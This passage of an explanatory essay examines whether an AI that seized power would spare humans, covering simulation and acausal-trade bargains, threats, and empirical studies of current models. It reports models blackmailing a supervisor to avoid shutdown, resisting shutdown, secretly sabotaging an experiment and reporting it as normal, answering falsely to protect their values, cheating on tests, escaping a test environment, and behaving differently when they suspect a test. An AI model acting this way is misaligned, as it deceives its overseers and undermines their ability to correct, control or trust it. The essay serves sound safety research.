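Researchers could put an AI agent in charge of building projects of very different sizes and give it some minor reason to preserve a pond on each site. If it gave up about the same share of every budget to save the pond, that would suggest it cares in Greenblatt's sense. If it saved the pond on small projects but drained it on large ones, where the same share came to more money, its concern would look more like a fixed weight. Researchers could also train copies of a model on tasks where consideration for bystanders lowers the score, then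 measure how much consideration remained. This would help assess the argument, which Christiano found compelling, that continued training might remove kindness. To test for distorted concern, they could have an AI offer people help they didn't want, and record whether it stopped when people objected or looked for a way around them.

Results like these should shift opinions, but they would come from systems with few options. Yudkowsky remarks that we can't tell whether an easygoing friend would want to rule the universe, because nobody has offered him the chance. Similarly, we can't tell whether an AI would stay kind if it could gain a galaxy by letting people die, because no AI has yet been in that position.

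## Whether other agents could pay an AI to spare humans

An AI that cares nothing for humans might still keep them alive if someone else paid it to. Defeated humans would have little to offer, so the payment would have to come from aliens, from whoever was simulating the AI, or from civilisations it will never meet. They would have to pay in something the AI wants, such as paperclips or the matter to make them from. Sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so a payment of that size would probably be enough.

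### Selling humans to aliens

An AI spreading through space may eventually meet an alien civilisation. If the aliens wanted living humans, out of pity or curiosity, the AI could trade the humans for a few star systems. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why aliens would want humans if the AI didn't, then suggested that there could be many alien civilisations and only some of them would have to care.

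Suppose the AI sees a 1 percent chance of meeting aliens who would pay the equivalent of a millionth of its resources for the human race. The expected payment is one part in 100 million of its resources, ten times what it would give up by keeping people alive. But the aliens might pay as much for recordings of human minds, which Greenblatt thinks would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. The AI would then do better to scan everyone and let their bodies die. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's "brain-states" and sell them, but he still counts this as death.

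The payment would also come very late. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would have reached Earth already. Even if the AI and the aliens set out toward each other now at almost the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for 50 million years. An AI that valued each year even 1 percent less than the one before would give the payment practically no weight.

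A reader of the Redwood Research notes estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance that aliens would give an AI a reason to spare people. The reader doubted that enough aliens would care about humans in particular, rather than being just as content with a trillion happy beings elsewhere.

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* suggests sending aliens a message now. In it, humans would ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and promise to do the same for AIs that aliens built. An AI built on Earth would probably read the message too, in its training data. This could give it a reason to keep people alive instead of only storing records of them, but only if the aliens could find out how it had behaved millions of years earlier, despite its strong incentive to lie.

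### A test the AI can't rule out

A simulator could pay much sooner. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) imagines a human civilisation that keeps control of its AIs and comes to own a large part of the universe. The civilisation uses a little of this wealth to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI, in enough detail to fool a young AI that has just taken over.

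To pass the test, the AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave people unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real. The people running the test then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people or tries to find out first whether its world is real, they stop it and give it at most a computer to run on. An AI that has taken over the real world can't tell that nobody is testing it, so it has a reason to behave the same way.

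Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* briefly discusses a version called "anthropic capture".

In the simplest form of the bet, the AI gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in a simulation. Sparing people is then worthwhile if it puts the chance of a simulation above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. Since the real cost is mostly delay, it is better to measure everything as a share of the resources the AI could get by conquering a real universe. The AI should spare people if

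q × r > (1 − q) × c

Here q is the probability the AI assigns to being tested, r is the reward and c is what it gives up by sparing people. If c is a billionth, q is one in a thousand and r is one in 100,000, the left side is one part in 100 million, about ten times the right side. So an AI that was 99.9 percent sure its world was real would still do better by sparing everyone.

Running more simulations would raise q, but it would also divide the reward fund among more AIs, so the incentive to spare humans would stay about the same. Suppose humans keep control in one out of every thousand worlds like this one, and in each of those worlds they set aside a hundred-thousandth of their resources for rewards. If they run one simulation, q is 0.1 percent and the AI in it gets the whole fund. If they run a million, q rises to 99.9 percent, but each AI gets a millionth of the fund. In both cases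 the AI's expected gain from mercy is about ten times its expected loss.

The number of simulations therefore cancels out. What matters is p, the share of worlds in which humans keep control, and f, the fraction of their resources they spend on rewards:

p × f > (1 − p) × c

| Share of worlds where humans keep control | Fraction of their resources they must spend |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in a billion |
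| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | Practically everything |

Matolcsi still favours running many simulations, because the first AI to take over might base its decision on which world it is probably in, rather than on the total number of paperclips it would get across worlds.

The bet also depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants to turn this particular Earth into a data centre has no use for a planet elsewhere. An AI that mainly wants to survive should be easier to persuade, since one more planet adds little to its safety and someone could switch it off if it fails the test. Matolcsi at first hoped that such an AI might hand power to a successor that shared human values. He later agreed that this would probably fail, because other simulators could make the AI similar offers.

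### Trading with someone it will never meet

The second formula would be the same if nobody ran a simulation, provided that each side could predict the other in some other way. Matolcsi accepts that his proposal is basically acausal trade, in which agents that never interact cooperate by predicting each other. It would work like this:

1. A civilisation that kept control of its AIs wants people in other worlds to survive.
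2. It works out what misaligned AIs tend to want, and which of them would spare people in return for payment.
3. It makes some paperclips for the paperclip maximisers that would, and none for those that wouldn't.
4. A paperclip maximiser somewhere else predicts all this and spares its humans, because doing so leads to more paperclips overall.

For the trade to work, the AI has to care about extra paperclips that it will never see. The other worlds might be distant parts of a very large universe. They might also be branches of our own, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right and the universe keeps splitting into versions in which different things happen.

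In this trade, the luckier civilisation gives the AI planets that it could have filled with happy people. One commenter on Matolcsi's post described the trade as a multiplier on success, because it can spread the benefits of keeping control to more worlds but can't happen if no civilisation keeps control.

### Whether anyone could afford it

Soares argued in an earlier post that decision theory would not save humanity. He said an AI that is good at decision theory trades only if doing so gets it more of what it wants, not out of fellow feeling, so nobody can obtain half the universe from it by offering less than half a universe. Matolcsi accepts this but says his proposal asks for one planet and offers more than one in return.

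In reply, Soares argues that the buyers may be far too rare. Someone can give humanity a 20 percent chance of keeping control without thinking that it keeps control in 20 percent of branches. An engineer might likewise be 50 percent sure that a bridge will hold, even though it would either hold in nearly every branch or fall in nearly every branch. If the humans who lose control are 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, the humans who keep control make up about one part in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Soares calculates that they would struggle to buy the losers a single star, even with everything they had.

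Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that a few chance events at conception decided whether Soares would exist. If his work on AI safety lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, they argued, a little luck decades ago can change the outcome in at least that share of branches, which is vastly more than one in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

This answers the most extreme version of the objection well, but it doesn't show that survivors could pay. If they existed in one branch in ten billion, they would need about a sixth of everything they owned to compensate AIs for a month's delay, and they couldn't afford to pay a full billionth of all resources. Greenblatt agrees that such odds would make trade difficult, but guesses that evolved life ends up controlling about half of all resources, and that the deal would still be fairly cheap if the figure were one in a thousand.

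Soares replied that the 75 coin tosses mainly concerned people who were already about to die. He agreed that going back 50 years would make successful branches much easier to find, since different people would be born. But he said survivors from such an early branch would have many more lost worlds to rescue, and less reason to care about this one in particular.

Other species could also contribute. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will keep control of their AIs could all adopt a policy of rescuing those that lose it, much as homeowners insure each other against fire. Soares thinks the premiums would be high because the failures are correlated, and insurance works badly when most of the insured suffer losses together.

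### Whether they would want to pay

Survivors might have better uses for their planets. Soares guesses that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two half the size, so survivors would lose by sharing theirs. Matolcsi agrees that a total utilitarian would refuse the deal, but thinks that people who fear for their families would accept it. He estimates that an AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of its reachable resources from a year's delay. If today's 8 billion people divided the universe equally, 80 of them would together own that much.

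These people would no longer be in danger, though, and might see no reason to pay. One commenter compared their promise to a child's vow to spend all their future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult might well keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of their wealth that way. Humans could also make up for an AI's doubts about the promise by offering more. If the AI thought they had a 50 percent chance of keeping their word, it would value the offer half as much, so they could offer twice as much.

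Other AIs might bid against humans. In Soares's example, an AI in another world offers to make two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turns one planet into staples. But an AI that wanted only as many staples as possible would never give up more planets than it gained, so its best offer would barely cover what the paperclip maximiser lost. As Matolcsi says, people who badly want to save Earth would offer much more.

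Soares also objected that rescuers couldn't tell which lost civilisations had really existed and would waste their payments on imaginary ones. He withdrew this objection while negotiating a bet on the question with Matolcsi, because rescuers could instead look for real species nearby that were about to build a dangerous AI. Soares then concluded that the scheme amounted to selling humans to local aliens, who could buy them directly without running a simulation. He expects many such buyers to act on whims, so the humans they bought might have a weird future rather than a nice one.

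The offers could work even if civilisations like ours keep control only fairly rarely, but they would fail if success is as rare as Soares suspects. Nobody knows how to measure how often such civilisations succeed. This uncertainty makes it hard to be nearly certain that an AI would kill everyone, but it is a poor basis for confidence that the AI wouldn't.

### Cooperation without a bargain

Agents might also cooperate without predicting what any particular partner will do. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) explains this idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If you play a prisoner's dilemma against a near-perfect copy of yourself in another room, your choice doesn't affect the copy, but if you cooperate, you learn that the copy very probably cooperates too. In a large enough universe, many agents may reason similarly.

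Suppose a paperclip maximiser can do a distant civilisation a favour by sparing its own humans. The AI would lose 1 unit of value by doing so, and the civilisation could do it a favour worth 10. Helping is worthwhile if the AI's decision to help raises its estimate of the chance that the civilisation helps too by more than 10 percentage points. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* notes that agents in a classic acausal trade usually want to verify that the other side is cooperating, whereas agents in this kind of cooperation don't.

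In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says this reasoning seems enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares replied that it had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. DiGiovanni (2025) objects in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that an agent's choices may be correlated mostly with those of agents who share its values. If so, a paperclip maximiser that spared humans would learn something about other paperclip maximisers, but very little about anyone who wanted humans to live.

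### An AI that isn't interested

An AI might reject such reasoning and consider only what its actions cause. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who take acausal effects into account don't necessarily gain more resources than others, so competition needn't produce AIs that think this way. The possibility of being in a simulation could still influence an AI that considers only causes, because if it is being tested, sparing humans will cause it to be rewarded. But it would have to take that possibility seriously. Matolcsi notes that some politically shrewd people would never give up anything real for hypothetical simulators.

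Greenblatt points out that an AI has to make its largest sacrifices during and just after a takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant civilisations. It could keep people alive until it had studied whether anyone would pay, and kill them if it decided that nobody would. By then it would already have accepted most of the delay caused by sparing them, so it would gain less by killing them.

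None of these offers would do much to prevent killing during the takeover. Matolcsi proposes reducing the AI's reward in proportion to the number of people it kills. But to an AI still fighting for control, even a slightly better chance of winning would be worth more than a few planets.

### Threats

Someone who can pay an AI to spare people can also pay it to hurt them. The Redwood Research notes mention threats as one reason an AI might want to harm people who no longer have any power. If a distant civilisation is willing to pay for human lives, an AI that holds eight billion people captive could threaten to torture them unless it is paid much more. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, but would probably lead to outcomes worse than death if it happened.

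One defence against threats is never to pay. Carrying out a threat uses resources and earns nothing from a victim who is certain to refuse. Soares expects capable agents to refuse threats for this reason. But this works only if the AI knows its target will refuse. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that very intelligent agents can still end up in conflicts that leave everyone worse off, because a strategy can be the best choice given what an agent knows and still turn out badly. An AI that expected only one civilisation in ten to pay might still decide that hurting its captives was worthwhile.

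Matolcsi rules out threats in his proposal. An AI that fails the test still gets a computer to run on, so that it is no worse off than if nobody had created it. Commenters nevertheless warned him against making a binding promise to carry out the plan, since nobody yet understands how to handle acausal blackmail. He instead promised only to support the plan if no serious reason against it turned up.

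Distant rewards could also work against humans before any takeover. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes AIs that want whatever training or selection favours, such as a high reward. Such an AI might help other AIs take over because it expected them to reward it afterwards. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that many of these AIs would take few resources to satisfy, so outsiders might be able to influence them without breaking into a developer's systems. If the promise of a reward it cannot see could persuade an AI to spare people, a larger promise might persuade it to help overthrow them.

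## What current AI systems do when people stand in the way

Researchers can test what a model does when a person stands in the way of its goal, and they can make models choose between human lives and other things. No experiment can show whether an AI would take over the world. The best-known results from both kinds of test date from 2025, and many newer models behave differently.

### Blackmail at an imaginary company

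In June 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment. A model read and answered emails at a fictional company and had a goal, such as serving American interests. As Thorstad recounts, the model learned from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the supervisor just as often, and GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 80 percent of the time.

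In those runs the company had changed direction and wanted to replace the model with one that would follow the new policy, so the model faced both a threat and a conflict of goals. The researchers also tested each factor separately and found that either could be enough for some models. For example, a conflict of goals led some to leak confidential documents even when nobody planned to replace them. With neither factor present, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared, so the models were reacting to the obstacle rather than misbehaving at random.

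*I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises a more extreme scenario, in which an executive is trapped in a room where the oxygen and temperature are falling. Models often did not report the emergency, which in the story meant letting the executive die. Anthropic itself described this scenario as "highly improbable".

In these stories, the model was about to be replaced by a successor that would work towards something else, so its best peaceful option, in Carlsmith's terms, was worth close to zero. The results show what models did in that position, but not how often they would face it in real work. Blackmailing one supervisor is also a much smaller act than disempowering humanity. The trapped executive's death would have helped the model avoid replacement, so the models' choices in that story are weak evidence about whether an AI that had already taken power would let people live.

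### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In a simpler test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

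How often models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Adding that models should comply even if this interrupted their task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67 percent. Instructing it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2 percent.

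Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models that they could let the shutdown happen by carrying on to the next task, and the models stopped resisting. The models also stopped resisting when the researchers gave replacement by a more capable system as the reason for the shutdown. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after being given that reason.

Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task, that nothing dangerous would have happened if the models had kept running, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. These are good reasons to think that the models were mostly unsure which instruction took priority. The experiment still shows that a model can disable a shutdown mechanism to finish its maths problems, even when its instructions contain no special goal or threat.

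### What made the blackmail stop

Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in its test. The company's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), considers three possible explanations for the earlier behaviour: safety training accidentally rewarded it, it spread from training on other tasks, or safety training had gaps. The paper favours the third, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations and so had not taught the model how to behave when it could act by itself. On this account, when the model met an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about AIs.

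One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also tried several remedies:

- They trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining a similar temptation. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent.
- They used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. The rate fell to about 3 percent.
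- They used a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This worked equally well, though it looked nothing like the test.
- In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AIs. Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent.

A perfect score on a test doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour by Opus 4.5 in situations they haven't tested. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from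 learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

### New scenarios in 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six companies. In one scenario, an AI agent works on a research project at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment that would take away a model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader has overruled the agent.

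Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the experiment would alert the team, who would probably restart it, so it secretly made the procedure ineffective and reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked very specific questions. Other models mostly interfered openly, blocking or changing the experiment without permission but telling the team. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 for half of the models tested.

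| Model | Secret sabotage | Open interference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

Twenty runs are too few to show that a model is safe. A model that secretly sabotaged one run in ten would still have about a 12 percent chance of sabotaging none of the 20. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by repeatedly testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may exploit weaknesses particular to that model.

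In the most informative experiment, researchers asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. In every transcript the other AI had refused for ethical reasons, such as not wanting to help with mass surveillance, so the correct answer was always "no". The researchers varied only what they told the models would happen to the answers. When told that "no" answers would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview answered falsely 85.6 percent of the time. When told that "yes" answers would serve as the bad examples instead, it answered falsely 16.7 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 percent.

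Some Claude models gave false answers even when they could decline to answer. Stricter instructions about what counted as obedience greatly reduced these false answers. In the original version, the models shown from other companies answered falsely 1 to 14 percent of the time, but Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about issues that matter especially to Claude models.

This experiment is fairly direct evidence that a model will mislead people to preserve particular values in future models, a behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. But the models were trying to prevent mass surveillance and the distress of other AIs, so they were not indifferent to harm. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an AI with good intentions can undermine human control, but gives no reason to think it would let people die.

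In another scenario from the same study, the founder of a failing company asked an AI agent to help hide a payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In those runs, the models were doing what the founder asked, so they could harm investors without having a goal of their own or a human in their way. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 acted against the founder by sending warnings from his laptop.

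### Cheating to finish the job

An agent that cheats on a task treats the rules as an obstacle, so cheating is a small and very common version of the behaviour the argument predicts. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tests cover 25 scenarios, and agents can fail by tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

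That agent removed a file another team needed because doing so completed its task, not out of hostility toward the team. The file was the only loss in this case, but an AI-run industry might likewise use up farmland that people need.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Google's larger Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. The differences between companies suggest that making models more capable doesn't inevitably make them cheat. But even at the lowest rate, an agent would cheat about eight times in a thousand such tasks.

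Agents may also behave worse in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. If the teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 percent copied it. On new problems, 70 percent of these agents cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work. A low rate of cheating by a single agent is therefore weak evidence that a large team will behave well.

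AI models cheat more on harder tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

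Some of this behaviour has affected people outside tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, to pressure him into changing his mind.

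Such cases are uncommon but not extremely rare. *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found severe cases of evading oversight in about 2 percent and of falsely claiming success in about 2 percent, though the two groups may overlap. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and took steps to hide something.

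None of these agents tried to take over. They were mostly trying to finish something within hours, and taking over would not have helped. The incidents are better evidence that agents will push past people in their way than that they will seek lasting power over them.

### What models say a life is worth

Evidence about the second half of the argument is thinner. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models value by making them choose. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then looked for a set of scores that would predict the answers. They gave each event x an average score μ<sub>x</sub> and a spread σ<sub>x</sub>, which allows for inconsistent answers:

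P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ converts the result into a probability, so equal scores give 50 percent and a result of 1 gives about 84 percent. Scores of this kind fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1 percent of the time.

To compare different numbers of lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each group of people, where N is the number of lives saved:

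U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose N lives score a ln(N) + b, where a is 1 for both Americans and Japanese people, and b is 0 for Americans and 2.3 for Japanese people. Ten American lives then score ln(10), or about 2.3, the same as one Japanese life. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, valued American and Japanese lives at roughly this ratio. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

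Other results were mixed. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which could make them harder to correct. But most were also more averse to outcomes in which AIs gained power by force.

The exchange rates depended heavily on how the models were asked. One reader noticed that the question never said the people in the other option would die, so a model might treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more pleasant one. When the reader spelled out who would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The reader also found that a smaller version of the model valued healthy years for "you" much more than healthy years for an AI assistant of its own type, so some of the apparent selfishness may have come from the word "you". A member of the research team replied that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates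 much closer to one to one.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same choices into everyday tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of preferences across five models hardly changed, but the details did. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Human life and self-preservation were among the least stable topics. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing "AI self-modification" above preventing a single death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts. Trhlik and colleagues note that Anthropic also found, in its system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview, that the model's preferences shifted with who asked and how.

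Even a stable preference may not influence what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to write essays, grant summaries and other texts for an imaginary competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would pay for something the model had ranked high or low, such as saving members of a particular group. Judges who didn't know which prize was on offer preferred the text written for the favoured prize 51.2 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Urging the models to do their best raised the corresponding figure to 76.8 percent, so they could have worked harder.

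The models may not have believed the prize was real, and a preference that doesn't affect the quality of an essay might still affect a choice between two actions. But the result makes it hard to read the exchange rates as goals that models actively pursue. The exchange rates are also weak evidence of whether a future AI would have the slight concern for people that Christiano expects. That depends on what the AI would give up for people when it had real alternatives, and no experiment here made a model give up anything.

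### Why models do these things

The models that chose blackmail often wrote out something close to Russell's point about fetching coffee. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model writes that its goal is to serve American interests and that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", then decides to use the affair. A model's written reasoning may not be what drives its behaviour. The labelling experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on that reasoning and shows that models' answers changed when the consequences of those answers changed.

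Some current models work out how to get past people to reach a goal, at least sometimes. If this is the main reason they resort to blackmail, more capable systems could be much more dangerous, because they would find better plans and would notice when a plan was likely to fail. Training them not to blackmail would do little to prevent plans that nobody had thought of.

A different explanation is that the models were acting out a familiar story. Human writing is full of AIs that fight back against being switched off, and the fictional emails read like the beginning of such a story. The effects of changing the AI's name and of training on better stories suggest that this explains much of the blackmail in 2025. That would be fairly good news, because developers can change the role a model has learned to play. But an AI that acts out a takeover with access to real weapons is as dangerous as one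 that intends to take over. And as developers train models more heavily on completing long tasks, the models' behavior may depend less on stories and more on a habit of using whatever works.

Confusion about instructions seems to explain most of the Palisade results, and it explains part of the cheating too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models hacking challenges and found that the strictest warnings cut cheating from 33 to 8.5 percent. However, eight models still cheated successfully, four cheated more than before, and some of the cheating shifted to methods that are harder to prevent by blocking web searches. Confusion does not fully explain the cheating that remained, because the warnings explicitly prohibited it.

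More capable systems should misunderstand instructions less often. That should reduce any danger that comes only from misunderstanding, but not the danger from a system that understands an instruction and ignores it.

Finally, models may behave differently because they suspect a test. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in about 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear pattern of this kind in the sabotage scenario. It mentioned a possible test in 12 of 20 runs and secretly committed sabotage in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8.

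Models' suspicion that they are being tested could make the results too alarming, if they misbehave because they think nobody will get hurt. It could also make the results too reassuring, as the figures for Opus 4 suggest. Newer models may also have read about the blackmail scenario, which is now famous. This can't explain the improvements in Kutasov and colleagues' own experiments, because they used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the scenario, but it could have contributed to the perfect scores of later models. Agents trying to pass a test can also harm people outside it, as the Hugging Face break-in shows.

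If an AI capable of taking over could tell tests from real opportunities to do so, its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how it would act when it had a real one. If it could never be sure which it faced, it might keep behaving well, much as Matolcsi hopes a misaligned AI would. That would protect people only while the AI thought that someone who could still stop or reward it might be watching.

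## How many people would die, and how survivors would live

The published estimates of how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over range from about half of humanity to nearly everyone. All of them are guesses, because no test of a current model can show how many people would survive. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from a few inputs that nobody can measure yet.

### Greenblatt's estimate

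In September 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 percent and expected about 50 percent of people to die. The second figure is an average over many possible outcomes, so half of humanity isn't necessarily the most likely death toll.

Industrial expansion is the largest danger in the estimate. Greenblatt works out in four steps how often most people would survive it:

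1. There is an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to spare people, either because they care or because someone pays them.
2. In 20 percent of those cases the motive isn't enough, for instance because rival AIs are racing each other. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 68 percent, which Greenblatt rounds to 70.
3. There is perhaps a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, which would overcome most such obstacles. This cuts the 20 percent to 15 and raises survival to about 72 percent.
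4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which brings survival to about 75 percent.

In the other 25 percent of cases, expansion kills a large share of humanity. That includes a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

Greenblatt adds a 4 percent chance of extinction from AIs that want people dead or drastically changed, and a 5 percent chance from the takeover itself. If expansion didn't kill everyone, the takeover would kill about a quarter of people on average. The three chances of extinction sum to 24 percent, or 22 percent if we treat them as independent, and Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die from all causes. The expected death toll is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent of people.

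### Which guesses matter most

A cruder formula makes it easier to see what drives the result:

share who die = 1 − m × s × (1 − t)

Here m is the chance that the AIs have a motive to spare people, s is the chance that the motive is strong enough, and t is the share of people who die in the takeover. The formula assumes everyone dies if the motive is missing or too weak, and it ignores AIs that want people dead. With Greenblatt's figures of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.25, it gives 46 percent, fairly close to the full estimate. The table changes one figure at a time.

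| Figure changed | Share who die |
|---|---|
| None | 46 percent |
| Chance of a motive: 12.5 percent instead of 85 | 92 percent |
| Chance that the motive is enough: 20 percent instead of 85 | 87 percent |
| Share killed in the takeover: 90 percent instead of 25 | 93 percent |

Because the formula multiplies the three figures, a pessimist about any one of them ends up near 90 percent. Greenblatt's readers disputed all three.

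The 12.5 percent is the middle of one reader's range for the chance that the AI would have any motive to spare people. Most of it comes from the chance involving aliens mentioned earlier, with about 1 percent each for concern left over from training and for trade with humans in other branches. The reader argued that developers who gave an AI real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI that took over would care a great deal about people, but a weaker reason to rule out the slight concern that Greenblatt has in mind. Another commenter would go no higher than 25 percent for kindness and 50 percent for trade, and personally thought both were much less likely. At those upper limits, the chance of at least one of the two motives would be about 63 percent if they were independent.

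The second figure depends on whether an AI that cares slightly about people would give them a share of its resources or only a small fixed weight in its decisions. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought Greenblatt had the default backwards, and that a small motive would normally not be enough to spare people. The commenter added that a weak preference might not last through a long plan, because the AI could change its mind many times. Suppose an AI could stop sparing people at any of 500 points, and has a 99 percent chance of continuing to spare them at each. People would then have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving all 500. They would be much safer with an AI that decided once, built shelters, and left the people in them alone.

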